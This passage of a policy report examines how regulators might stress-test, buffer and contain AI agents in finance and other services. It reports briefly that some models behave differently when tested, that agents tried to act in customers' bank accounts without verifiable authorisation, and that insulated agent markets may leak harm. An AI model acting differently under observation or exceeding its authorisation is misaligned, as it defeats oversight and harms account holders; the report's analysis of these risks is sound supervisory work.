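Connections that do little harm separately can be dangerous together, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example of technical routes and persuasion. But the figures are rough because each row is based on only 20 runs.

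The paper also reports a tipping point when the strength of the bad-news effect is about 0.10. First Republic usually survived below that level and usually failed above it. This cannot be a general threshold, because the table shows 13 failures in 20 runs with the effect switched off.

The model is weak evidence about how AI agents would treat a bank. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the banks' decline to match real events and chose the level of withdrawals at which each bank would close. They also told the language model that a depositor is more likely to withdraw when neighbours are worried or many people have just left, so some of the panic came from their instructions. When they replaced the language model with a simple formula, the main patterns stayed the same, so the result comes mostly from the connections between depositors. An AI stress test should include the same check, since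 it shows whether the agents' behaviour affects the result.

### What British authorities have agreed to do

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee demanded that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, carry out "AI-specific stress testing". It wanted firms to be ready for market shocks caused by AI.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable but rejected the Committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. The Bank was studying how AI might affect the economy and markets, and would use the results in its existing stress tests. It was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber attacks and technical failures, and working with other central banks on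 simulations of AI traders.

Breeden did not promise a separate AI test or give a date for one. Much of the work she described concerns how AI could affect banks from outside, such as through a fall in the share prices of AI companies. Only the simulations examine how agents behave together. The Bank argues that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although Breeden accepted that this could change rapidly. That is a fair reason not to impose a compulsory test yet, but there is also reason to develop the methods quickly, given how fast the risk could grow and that the first system-wide exercise took well over a year.

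The simulation work became public in June as Project Logos, a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will manage investment portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to know what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies this, and which interventions help. In the speech *Agents of change* that month, Breeden (2026) said such work could also examine safeguards, including switches that stop trading across a whole market.

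The partners plan to produce a prototype and a report, but in late August 2026 BIS still listed the project as ongoing and had published no results. The results will concern portfolio managers, so testing agents that make payments or order medical supplies would require a separate exercise.

### Can anyone trust the results?

Simulated agents may not behave like deployed ones. Wang and Saxena deliberately left out most features of real trading systems, such as teams of agents that debate each decision, but they checked some of these simplifications. A longer prompt that imitated such a team still led to selling in most cases. When they replaced their table of probabilities with about 10,000 live decisions by Luna, 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, just as before. Testing companies' actual agents, with their real settings, in a copy of the market would give stronger evidence,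 but a supervisor would need the companies' cooperation or the power to demand it.

Results also go out of date. In one variation, Hansen and Lee used red for good hints and green for bad ones, and explained this to the models. Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, while its successor, Claude 3.7, was unaffected. An annual test could pass or fail a model that nobody uses any more. But testing agents is much cheaper than testing banks or paying human volunteers, so supervisors could repeat the same scenarios after every major update. They would still have to find out which version each company was running.

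A model may also recognise the test. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini a false report from 2013, in which hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to say that an attack had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the report said "the President" instead of Obama's name, Gemini sold in 96 percent. It had apparently remembered the event rather than learned to doubt such reports. Past crises are therefore poor test material unless the organisers disguise them. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Supervisors can write new scenarios, keep them secret and compare the results with logs of ordinary work, but they cannot be sure that a model was unaware of the test.

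There is also no agreed pass mark for agents, whereas the 6 percent minimum in 2009 built on decades of rules about bank capital. One option is to compare each result with that of the same system without agents, as Wang and Saxena did. Another is to limit how long a service may be unavailable, as British banks and insurers already have to do for each of their important services. The comparison works for a market that people could run alone, but it makes little sense for a service that exists only because of agents.

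These problems matter less if the aim is to find weaknesses. When a simulated market crashes because every agent has a stop-loss, the designers can examine the mechanism and fix it, even if they doubt the exact number of agents needed to cause the crash. A simulation without a crash is much weaker evidence, because the designers may have left out the connection that would cause one. The Bank of England used its system-wide exercise to learn how firms' reactions combine, not to pass or fail each firm.

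An official stress test could even make agents more alike, as a detailed rulebook could, because companies would have a reason to copy the model and settings that passed. Copying them would also spread any fault the test missed.

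## What could stand in for capital and liquidity

A bank that fails a stress test can raise capital, and one that might run short of cash can hold more of it. If a test shows that a population of AI agents could do serious harm, it is less clear what their owners should hold more of. One 2026 paper argues that agents have no equivalent of capital, while another from the same year adapts bank capital rules to AI developers.

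### What capital absorbs

Capital comes from a bank's owners, and the bank has usually lent most of it out rather than keeping it in a vault. It absorbs losses by shrinking, while the bank's debts stay the same.

| | At the start | After a $4 loss | After a $7 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | $100 | $96 | $93 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | $94 | $94 | $94 |
| Capital | $6 | $2 | −$1 |

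To decide how much capital it needs, a bank first estimates what it will lose in an average year:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Loss given default is the share of a loan the bank fails to recover, and exposure is the amount borrowers owe. If a bank expects 2 percent of borrowers to default on loans totaling $100, and expects to recover 60 percent of what they owe, its expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $100, or $0.80. The bank covers this by charging slightly more interest.

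Capital covers the losses in bad years that interest does not. If a recession makes 12 percent of borrowers default, the bank loses $4.80. The extra interest covers 80 cents of that, and capital has to cover the other $4. The Basel formula for loans sets capital high enough to cover such losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

### Putting numbers on an agent's harm

Chapter 1 of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adapts the expected-loss formula to one agent carrying out one task:

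expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to go wrong. If every step has the same small chance h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in T steps is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

When h is 0.001, the probability of at least one harmful action is 9.5 percent over 100 steps and 18.1 percent over 200. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles this probability, but their formula gives slightly less than double because a 200-step task with a harmful action in both halves is counted only once. The gap is wider for longer tasks, where the probability rises from 63 percent at 1,000 steps to 86 percent at 2,000. Their claim could be true if early mistakes made later ones more likely, which is plausible for an agent that works from its own notes, but the formula assumes that h is constant.

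Severity is the damage that remains after people have repaired what they can. It depends on the chance that someone notices the problem in time and the chance that they can then fix it. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the action affects.

Suppose a refund agent takes 100 steps per task, and a harmful action overpays 50 customers by $200 each. Staff notice in time in 80 percent of cases and recover the money in 75 percent of those, so they recover 60 percent overall and lose an average of $80 per customer. With a 9.5 percent chance of a harmful action per task, the expected harm is 0.095 × $80 × 50, or about $380. A rule that lets the agent pay only ten customers before someone checks its work would cut this to about $76.

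Multiplying averages in this way understates the danger from attackers, because one attack can make harmful actions more likely, delay detection and open up more accounts. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the true expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the three averages. Attacks occurred in 3 percent of episodes but accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. One episode in 1,000 caused more than 210 times the average harm. The parameters are illustrative, but under such conditions a reserve based on average harm would be much too small.

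### Three reasons to doubt an equivalent

Nagaraj and Lee argue that owners of agents have nothing like capital to hold against these rare, severe cases, partly because the harms have no common unit. A single session might leak passwords, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and any exchange rate between these involves a hidden value judgement. But courts and insurers already put prices on injuries and breaches of privacy, so the lack of a common unit is a stronger objection to a single score for all harm than to holding money. A supervisor could also avoid the conversion by setting separate limits for leaked records and lost money.

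Another reason is that protections for agents are not interchangeable. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss on any loan, but spare reviewers cannot restore a deleted database. The effects of protections also cannot be added together. Suppose reviewers stop half of all harmful actions, and rollback (restoring an earlier state) repairs 60 percent of the damage from the rest. Together they leave 20 percent of the original harm. Rollback alone would remove 60 percent of the original harm, but with reviewers in place it removes only 30 percent.

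Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with a set of acceptable combinations of protections. This is a real difference from capital, but regulators could still set separate minimums for review, rollback and spending caps. Banks have a milder version of the same problem, since cash cannot make an insolvent bank solvent and capital cannot meet withdrawals if the bank has lent it out, and regulators set a minimum for each.

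The last reason is that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a stolen dataset, however much money the owner holds. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of spending on detection and rollback can satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm. The owner has to make the harmful action impossible, for example by withholding a permission. The proof assumes that review cannot stop the action in time, so it does not apply to a payment that waits for a person's approval.

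A financial buffer can help with irreversible harm if money can compensate the victims. One of the paper's examples of such harm is a payment that nobody can claw back, which money compensates well. Bank capital doesn't recover a bad loan either, but it ensures that the bank's owners bear the loss instead of its depositors. Money can compensate for a misdirected refund, but only partly for a leaked medical record, and not for a death.

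### Where money still works

AI companies already have capital in the accounting sense, and those that raised money by selling shares may have a lot of it. But a bank's capital protects depositors, whose claims are already on record. A person harmed by an agent may have to prove that a particular company is liable, and by then the company may have spent the money. A buffer for victims would have to be held where the company can't spend it.

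With a bond, the owner deposits money with a third party, which pays victims if the owner does not. This suits small operators, which may have little else to pay with. An owner who could lose the bond also has more reason to pay for prevention. However, someone would have to establish whose agent was at fault, and a bond large enough to cover rare, severe cases would tie up a lot of money.

With escrow, a third party holds a payment until both sides have done what they agreed. If an agent orders 400 boxes instead of 40, its owner has some time to notice before the seller receives the money. Because the payment can be reversed during that time, escrow reduces severity in the expected-harm formula as well as funding compensation. But sellers wait longer for their money, and escrow does nothing about leaked data.

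Insurance spreads losses over many owners, and a law could require it, as most countries do for drivers. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $100,000 loss. Claims average $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer with $2 million available each year would run short less than once in 500 years. If the losses all come from the same hidden fault in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the remaining year. Claims still average $1 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available to cover them.

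Insurance against faults in shared models only moves the need for capital from the owners to the insurer. Insurers might respond by capping their payouts or excluding these faults, which would leave victims unprotected in the event that most concerns a macroprudential supervisor. Compulsory insurance is therefore a reasonable buffer for ordinary, separate mistakes, but shared faults would need a much larger pool, perhaps modelled on the default funds of clearing houses, or a government guarantee.

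### Bank rules for AI developers

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) is more optimistic about applying bank regulation to AI. The paper maps six parts of Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, onto advanced AI. It covers the systems that leading developers use internally for research, testing and production, so it does not directly address agents with many different owners. It relies on three metrics.

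| Metric | What it measures | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | How much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals | Training calculations × autonomy × reach |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | How thoroughly testers have tried to make the model misbehave | Hours of testing × testers' independence × their access to the model |
| Alignment Robustness Score | How consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | A score from 0 to 1 on a standard set of tests |

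Autonomy and reach also run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous system or the most widely deployed model in the industry so far.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical Model X, which a developer uses as a research agent. Its training took 3 × 10^26 calculations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15. Multiplying these gives a Compute-at-Risk of about 3.2 × 10^25, which is below the illustrative threshold of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier. But the developer has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so the supervisor uses the upper estimates of 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The result is about 6.4 × 10^25, so the incomplete disclosure moves Model X into the strictest tier.

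Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those hours were worked by the developer's own staff and count as only 0.3 each because the staff are not independent. After all the adjustments, the total is 588 hours, 412 short of the required 1,000. A national safety institute could make up the difference with 1,030 hours of testing through a software connection with raised usage limits, or with 412 hours if it had full access to the model. The developer can therefore reduce the testing still needed by giving outsiders better access. The model's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the minimum of 0.75.

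As a result, Model X's developer has to isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to a system that feeds other software, freeze its user numbers and tools, and commission an independent evaluation. Compute-at-Risk resembles the risk-weighted assets from which regulators calculate a bank's required capital, but the developer has to supply safeguards rather than money. None of the three metrics absorbs a loss, so if Model X had already damaged another company's software, the scheme would not compensate that company.

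Both papers propose restricting what a dangerous system can do. Mehta calls these restrictions "buffers", while Nagaraj and Lee call them containment and deny that they are capital. The papers differ more on measurement. Mehta places models in tiers using a few standard scores, which are easy to compare but could hide the difference between a leak of medical records and a financial loss.

The scores are also easier to manipulate than a balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can look for a mismatch, but no such equation constrains an autonomy score. Even with that check, banks lowered their risk-weighted assets by choosing favourable assumptions. Basel III now bars banks that use their own models from using a figure below 72.5 percent of the one the standard method gives. Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits to limit manipulation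 of the scores, but accepts that the scheme could give false assurance if nobody can measure its inputs well. It would be safer to test the scores in a pilot before treating them as proof that a model is safe.

### Thirty days of cash

Capital does not help a bank that has good loans but no cash to pay depositors. Basel III therefore has a separate rule, the liquidity coverage ratio:

cash and easily sold assets ÷ expected net withdrawals over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

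Suppose the bank in the first table has $80 of insured household deposits and $14 from companies. The rule assumes that in a crisis perhaps 5 percent of the household money ($4) and 40 percent of the company money ($5.60) will leave. If no money is due to come in, the bank has to hold $9.60 in cash and assets such as government bonds. The 30 days are meant to give managers and regulators time to find a solution.

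In his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr questioned whether they would still have that time. He warned in Milan on 16 November that even legitimate AI agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) explained that an agent might detect that another bank pays more interest, or that its customer's bank is in trouble, and move the money automatically. A run could then take minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) from Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞.

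Runs were already fast without agents. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in one day in March 2023. Agents could make runs larger as well as faster, because they could move money for people who would otherwise have left it alone. In the example, if agents controlled 5 percent of household deposits and moved all of it, $4 would leave, which the rule already allows for. If they controlled 20 percent, $16 would leave, and the bank would run out of cash. A fast run can cause trouble even when the outflow is within what the rule allows for, because the bank may not be able to sell its bonds or borrow against them within minutes.

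Crosman (2026) reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make a mass withdrawal by agents unlikely any time soon. But according to EconoTimes, Barr said that major banks had already found agents attempting to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation.

信報財經新聞 reported that Barr called for customers to consent to specific actions and for technical limits on what agents can do. Asking a customer to confirm each large transfer would bring back some of the human delay that the 30-day rule relies on. Supervisors could also require banks to hold more cash against deposits that agents control. Both measures fit within existing bank regulation, because the bank holds the buffer and the agents are only a new reason it might need one.

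### Spare capacity instead of cash

Outside finance, the closest equivalent to a bank run is a sudden loss of service. If a hospital's scheduling agents stop working, it needs another way to make appointments in place within hours, however much money it has. A supervisor could adapt the liquidity coverage ratio by comparing the essential work an organisation must do during an outage with how much of that work it could do without its usual provider.

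Staff are the most independent backup, because they do not rely on any model. Suppose the hospital's agents handle 1,000 requests a day, of which 300 cannot wait. If each request takes a person six minutes, the urgent ones take 30 hours, or about a day's work for four people. Handling all 1,000 would take 12 or 13 people. Unlike a bond, this reserve loses its value if nobody uses it, because staff forget the procedures or leave, so the hospital would need regular practice days without agents.

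A fallback model is faster and usually cheaper, but the hospital has to test its agents on it in advance. Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so a fallback model protects better against outages than against errors. After a faulty update, the best fallback may be the previous version of the same model, if the provider keeps it available.

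Any fallback model needs computers to run on, and companies can share a small reserve of them if their failures are independent. Suppose 100 companies each lose service on 1 percent of days. A reserve large enough for five of them would fall short on fewer than one day in 1,000. But if all 100 use the same provider, they all need the reserve on the same day, and 95 of them get nothing. The reserve would have to be much larger and located in data centres that the provider does not run.

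Keeping that many chips idle would be very expensive. AI companies could instead use them to train new models and pause the training in an emergency, much as a bank earns interest on government bonds until it has to sell them. A bank that still runs short can borrow from the central bank, which can create money at once, but new data centres take much longer to build.

In June 2026, Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether financial firms need "enhanced recovery options" for cyber disruption, similar to those for bank failure. When a bank fails, deposit insurance gives customers access to their money, and the largest banks have debt that regulators can convert into capital so that services continue. For cyber disruption, one possibility was for an institution to take over another's basic functions, as in Power Banking, a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Others were a completely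 separate backup system and the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. She raised these as questions, so they are not yet Bank policy.

All three would help organisations that depend on agents, but each has a complication. An agent platform taking over from another would need the customer's data and permissions in a format it could read, and the two platforms would have to rehearse the switch. A separate backup would have to avoid every shared supplier, including a registry the customer has never heard of. Rebuilding an agent from last night's copy would also restore any false information already in its memory, such as the fake headline in Ren and colleagues' example. The owner would need older copies and logs detailed enough to show which copies were free of it.

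These measures are more promising than a direct copy of bank capital because they keep essential work going whatever caused the failure. They don't help people an agent has already harmed, so they would have to supplement insurance and limits on what agents may do.

### Buffers that tighten in good times

Bank regulators can also change the size of a buffer over time. Under Basel III, they can require extra capital of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets when lending grows unusually fast, and remove the requirement in a slump so that banks can absorb losses without all cutting their lending at once. One guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of borrowing to GDP has risen above its long-term trend.

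Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index to play the same role for AI. It would track growth in the combined Compute-at-Risk of the most important developers, results from tests for dangerous abilities, and progress on standard tasks. Safeguards would tighten when AI advanced quickly and relax when progress slowed. The supervisor would make the final decision but have to explain it publicly.

This would work more like a brake than like the bank buffer. Regulators release bank capital when losses arrive, because banks need it then, but relaxing safeguards during an attack on AI agents would make the damage worse. Mehta would relax them in calm periods instead, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. But a pause in technical progress is not necessarily safe, since companies may keep giving more work to their existing models.

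The main part of the index could miss that growth because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous and reached twice as many users, those scores would stay the same, and Compute-at-Risk would rise only if training used more computing power. The tests and standard tasks might reveal the greater autonomy but would not measure the wider reach. An absolute measure, such as the amount of essential work that agents do, would be better.

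Spare capacity is a more natural buffer of this kind, because organisations can build it in good times and use it in a crisis. Suppose they must be able to do half of their agents' essential work by other means. If agents' share of essential work rises from 20 to 60 percent, the required backup rises from 10 to 30 percent of all essential work. The requirement would tighten just as organisations were tempted to cut the staff who could take over. During an outage, the supervisor would let them use the backup without penalty and give them time to rebuild it.

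Even in banking, it is hard to persuade officials to tighten rules when nothing has gone wrong. In June 2026, Barr said that recent moves by the Federal Reserve and other regulators to weaken bank regulation and supervision threatened to increase risks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's Barr Warns Bank Deregulation Threatens Financial Stability* (2026). A requirement that rises automatically with agents' share of essential work would depend less on a supervisor's willingness to act during a boom, but it would give companies a reason to classify less of their work as essential.

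## Clearing houses and compulsory intermediaries

Each bank holds its own capital and cash, but firms that trade derivatives through a clearing house also share a buffer. In 2009, the G20 agreed that all standard derivatives should go through clearing houses. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a different kind of intermediary for AI agents, a controlled market that connects to the outside world only through checkpoints.

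### How a clearing house works

Suppose a fund agrees to buy a derivatives contract from a bank. Central clearing then has four parts:

1. The clearing house replaces the contract with two of its own. It sells to the fund and buys from the bank, so neither depends on the other's survival.
2. It nets each member's positions, which means adding up everything the member owes and is due, and settling only the difference.
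3. It collects margin. Members deposit enough to cover the likely loss if they fail and the clearing house has to pass their contracts to someone else. Members whose contracts lose value also pay over that loss, usually every day.
4. It keeps a default fund, to which all members contribute, for losses that exceed a failed member's margin.

Suppose firm A owes B $100, B owes C $90 and C owes A $80. The debts total $270, and if A fails before paying, B may be unable to pay C. The clearing house nets the debts by comparing what each firm owes with what it is due. A owes $20 more than it is due, while B and C are each due $10 more than they owe. A can therefore settle all three debts by paying $20, split equally between B and C.

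If a member fails, the clearing house draws on its resources in a fixed order. Suppose closing out the member's contracts costs $50 million. The clearing house first uses the member's margin ($30 million), then the member's own contribution to the default fund ($5 million), then some of its own capital ($3 million), and finally $12 million from the other members' contributions. Its owners lose money before the surviving members do, which gives them a reason to set margins high enough.

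When Lehman failed, the London clearing house LCH closed out interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion, using only about a third of Lehman's margin. But a trader's default at Nasdaq's Stockholm clearing house in 2018 cost €114 million more than the trader had put up, and the other members' contributions covered €107 million of that.

### Why clearing only one market can backfire

*Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2011) showed that clearing one class of derivatives can increase the total amount that firms stand to lose from each other's failure. Suppose firm A owes firm B $100 on credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and B owes A $90 on interest rate swaps. If either firm fails, the debts offset each other, so only $10 is at risk.

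Now a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps. A owes the clearing house $100, and B still owes A $90. These debts no longer offset each other, because they are between different parties. The clearing house could lose $100 if A fails, and A could lose $90 if B fails.

Clearing also has a benefit, because A can now offset its credit default swaps with B against those with every other dealer. This gain grows with the number of dealers. In the simplest version of Duffie and Zhu's model, there are N dealers and K classes of derivatives, all equally large and independent. Clearing one class reduces the average exposure, before margin, only if:

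K < N² / (4 × (N − 1))

With two classes, clearing helps only if there are at least seven dealers, and with four classes, only if there are at least 15. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to more varied networks. When a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class increases both the average size of exposures and their variability. In some other cases, the average rises but the variability falls.

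A clearing house for agents' payments could have the same drawback. If a retailer's agent buys stock on credit from a supplier that owes the retailer a refund for damaged goods, the two companies can normally offset the debts. They would lose that protection if only the agent's purchases went through the clearing house.

### What agents could clear

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) covers only agents that can create or discharge obligations, for example by paying for data or requesting settlement. A clearing house could handle these same dealings. If thousands of agents bought small services from each other all day, netting could replace most of the payments with one transfer per owner.

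Netting does not require a guarantee. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) describes the Cycles Protocol, which cancels debts that run in a circle without becoming a party to them. In the example with A, B and C, it would subtract $80 from each debt, so A would owe B $20 and B would owe C $10. This method is slightly less efficient than a clearing house, and B still bears the risk that A fails, but nobody needs to run a default fund.

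Guaranteeing delivery is harder. If a wholesaler's agent fails to supply 400 boxes of antibiotics, a clearing house could buy them elsewhere and charge the wholesaler for any difference in price. This works for standard goods with a known price. If an agent had promised custom software, the clearing house would have no obvious replacement to buy and no market price for calculating margin.

A leaked file, a bad instruction or a manipulated answer cannot be cleared. If A leaks B's customer list and B leaks A's, the leaks do not cancel out, because both groups of customers are harmed. An intermediary could compensate them, but it would then be an insurer and would have the same difficulty covering faults in shared models.

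Even when an obligation has a clear price, a valid payment does not prove that the agent did its job. *RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel room for the wrong date. The hotel provides what the agent ordered, so the card network has no grounds for a dispute, but the customer has lost money. The paper proposes comparing the result with a signed description of the task before the payment becomes final. Software and human checkers would assess the evidence, and any significant payment would require evidence that meets a standard set in advance. For instance, an agent's report that it had checked every citation in a contract would count for less than a database showing that one of the cited cases does not exist.

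De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call this clearing, but it is closer to arbitration than to a financial clearing house. Their system would decide who was at fault and what should happen to the money, while other institutions held the collateral and any default fund. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) covers the financial side, with standard rules for escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement. The evidence standard does not guarantee a correct verdict, and it cannot help if the agent itself wrote the wrong date into the task description.

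### Four separate functions

A financial clearing house combines four functions that an intermediary for agents could separate:

- Guaranteeing performance, by making good the loss if one side does not pay or deliver.
- Setting entry standards, such as proof of identity and security checks.
- Keeping one record of what all the participants have done.
- Stopping traffic, by suspending one participant or halting everyone.

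Only the guarantee requires obligations with a price. The others could help even with a leaked file. Entry standards could exclude badly secured agents, a shared record could show where the file went, and a block could stop it from going further.

A guarantee without entry standards would be risky. *TradeMech* (2026) points out that firms in a clearing house stop managing the risk of each other's default and rely on the clearing house's solvency instead. A seller's agent with guaranteed payment would likewise have little reason to check the buyer, so the intermediary would have to do it.

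### The insulated agent market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They call such an economy permeable if events inside it can easily affect the human economy, and they expect a very permeable one to emerge by default. One way to limit contagion would be to give agents their own currency, which the agents' owners could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A price collapse inside the sandbox would then have less direct effect outside it. But if owners lost confidence and all tried to exchange the currency at once, the result could resemble a bank run.

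A second paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), turns the idea into a more detailed design. Its main concern, which goes beyond financial contagion, is that many specialised agents might together acquire artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, without anyone noticing. The design would therefore separate the market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure.

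Suppose the pharmacy chain's agent wants to order antibiotics in such a market. The chain first has to prove its legal identity and register the agent, which must meet minimum safety standards. The agent registers a role, such as buyer, that determines which tools and data it can use. It reads the wholesaler's prices through a vetted gateway, software that lets through only approved kinds of request, and can't browse the web freely. A tamper-resistant ledger records the order, and a person checks it before any money leaves the market.

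For high-stakes tasks, the agent would also have to deposit a stake. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the stake would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. The market would set entry standards, keep one record and have circuit breakers to stop traffic, but its guarantee would be limited to the stakes and any insurance the participants had.

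Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem" in which the market must affect the outside world to be useful, but harm can escape through the same channels. Requiring human approval would not scale well. If 10,000 agents each took 100 consequential actions a day and each check lasted a minute, the market would need about 2,100 full-time reviewers. They would probably start approving requests without reading them, so human checks would be better reserved for large or irreversible actions.

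Coordination is also a problem. In the earlier paper, Tomašev and colleagues note that permeability depends on everyone's choices, so no single company can insulate the agent economy. A company that joined the controlled market would accept delays and costs while its competitors' agents kept using the open internet. A law could require everyone to join, but the case for one is untested because nobody has built a market of this kind at scale. The researchers recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses.

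### Payment systems that agents already use

Agents in 2026 have several ways to pay, and none is compulsory. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a payment into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. A different company may handle each stage, which is one reason nobody has a complete record.

With x402, a protocol that came from the crypto company Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks a currency such as the dollar, and receives the data it asked for. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) cites a reported total of hundreds of millions of x402 payments. Payments in the protocol's basic form are irreversible, which is fine for a one-cent data request but not for a flight the customer may cancel. Another form lets an agent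 deposit money once and sign a voucher for each purchase, so the seller can collect on many vouchers together. This reduces the number of transfers but does not net debts among several parties.

| System | What it does | Which functions it performs |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Pays for web requests, usually at once | None centrally, although each blockchain records the payments made on it |
| AP2 (Google) | Provides signed proof of what the user authorised and what the agent chose | Supplies evidence for a record but does not keep one |
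| Agentic Commerce Protocol (Stripe and OpenAI) | Standardises checkout messages between agents and shops | None itself, but the payment processor behind it can decline or refund payments |
| Agent Commerce Protocol (Virtuals) | Lets agents hire one another, with payment held in escrow | Records its own payments and can withhold them if work fails an evaluation |
| Agent Pay for Machines (Mastercard) | Verifies agents, limits their spending and settles payments | Sets entry standards, guarantees payment and can block spending above a limit |

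The protocol from Virtuals, a crypto platform for agents, is the closest to a marketplace with a central intermediary. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found 668 agent records whose payments all went to the same address, because every job in that marketplace settles through a single escrow contract. Escrow protects a buyer from paying for bad work, but it does not find a replacement or compensate the buyer for a missed deadline.

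Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* offers the clearest guarantee. The company backs the settlement of payments in certain currencies and formats, and agents need credentials from its network. Its earlier programme, Agent Pay, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. Visa also uses payment credentials to verify agents, as PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reported in November. These guarantees and checks concern payment, so they would not help the customer with the wrong hotel room.

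An operator that guarantees refunds takes on a risk similar to a clearing house's. Suppose a travel seller has received $10,000 for bookings, customers cancel $4,000 of them, and the seller has only $1,000 left. An operator that has promised refunds must pay the other $3,000. Mohammadkhani and colleagues propose that operators hold back part of each seller's income, delay payouts and cap the refunds that a seller could owe. These controls serve much the same purpose as the margin a clearing house collects. Their protocol is still a draft, and they have not yet measured how it performs in use.

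Each of these systems can refuse or withhold payments only on its own network. An agent that Mastercard rejects may still be able to pay with x402, and neither system can stop two agents from exchanging a harmful file for free. To perform the functions of the insulated market, an intermediary would have to control messages and tool access as well as money.

### The hub as the most dangerous node

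If 1,000 agents deal with one another directly, there can be 499,500 connections between them. If they all go through a hub, there are 1,000, which a supervisor can monitor much more easily. But the hub would be systemically important from the day the law made it compulsory, because a fault in it could affect every agent, and an attacker who took it over could read or alter everyone's traffic.

Financial regulators accept this concentration but plan for failures. EU clearing houses must have enough resources to survive the failure of the two members that would cause them the largest losses. They also need recovery plans for larger losses. One option is to pay less to members whose contracts have gained value. If the clearing house owes them $100 million but can collect only $80 million, it pays 80 cents on the dollar. If recovery fails, a public authority can take over and keep essential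 services running, a process called resolution.

A clearing house can also hurt its members by protecting itself. In FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*, the lawyer Steven Lofchie argues that the biggest risk is that clearing houses will save themselves from failing in a crisis by demanding so much collateral that the rest of the market crashes. In March 2020, clearing houses raised initial margin requirements by roughly $300 billion worldwide. If an agent market raised the stakes it requires in the middle of an attack, it could similarly lock out small companies just when they needed to order supplies.

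Recovery plans would work for an agent intermediary's financial losses, but a technical failure needs a different plan. A second operator would have to be ready to take over, as with agent platforms, and the law would have to specify what happens in the meantime. Stopping all traffic would prevent a hospital from ordering medicine, but letting agents deal directly while the gateway is down would mean an attacker can remove every safeguard by disabling it. A reasonable compromise would allow small, essential orders between companies that already know each other.

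Several smaller gateways might be safer than one. In finance, Duffie and Zhu found that separate clearing houses for different classes of derivatives always leave larger exposures than a single one for all of them. That result depends on netting, so it has little relevance to checking identities or blocking a poisoned tool. Gateways could share entry standards and a record format without sharing an operator. They would also need different software, or one bug could disable them all.

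### Power over access

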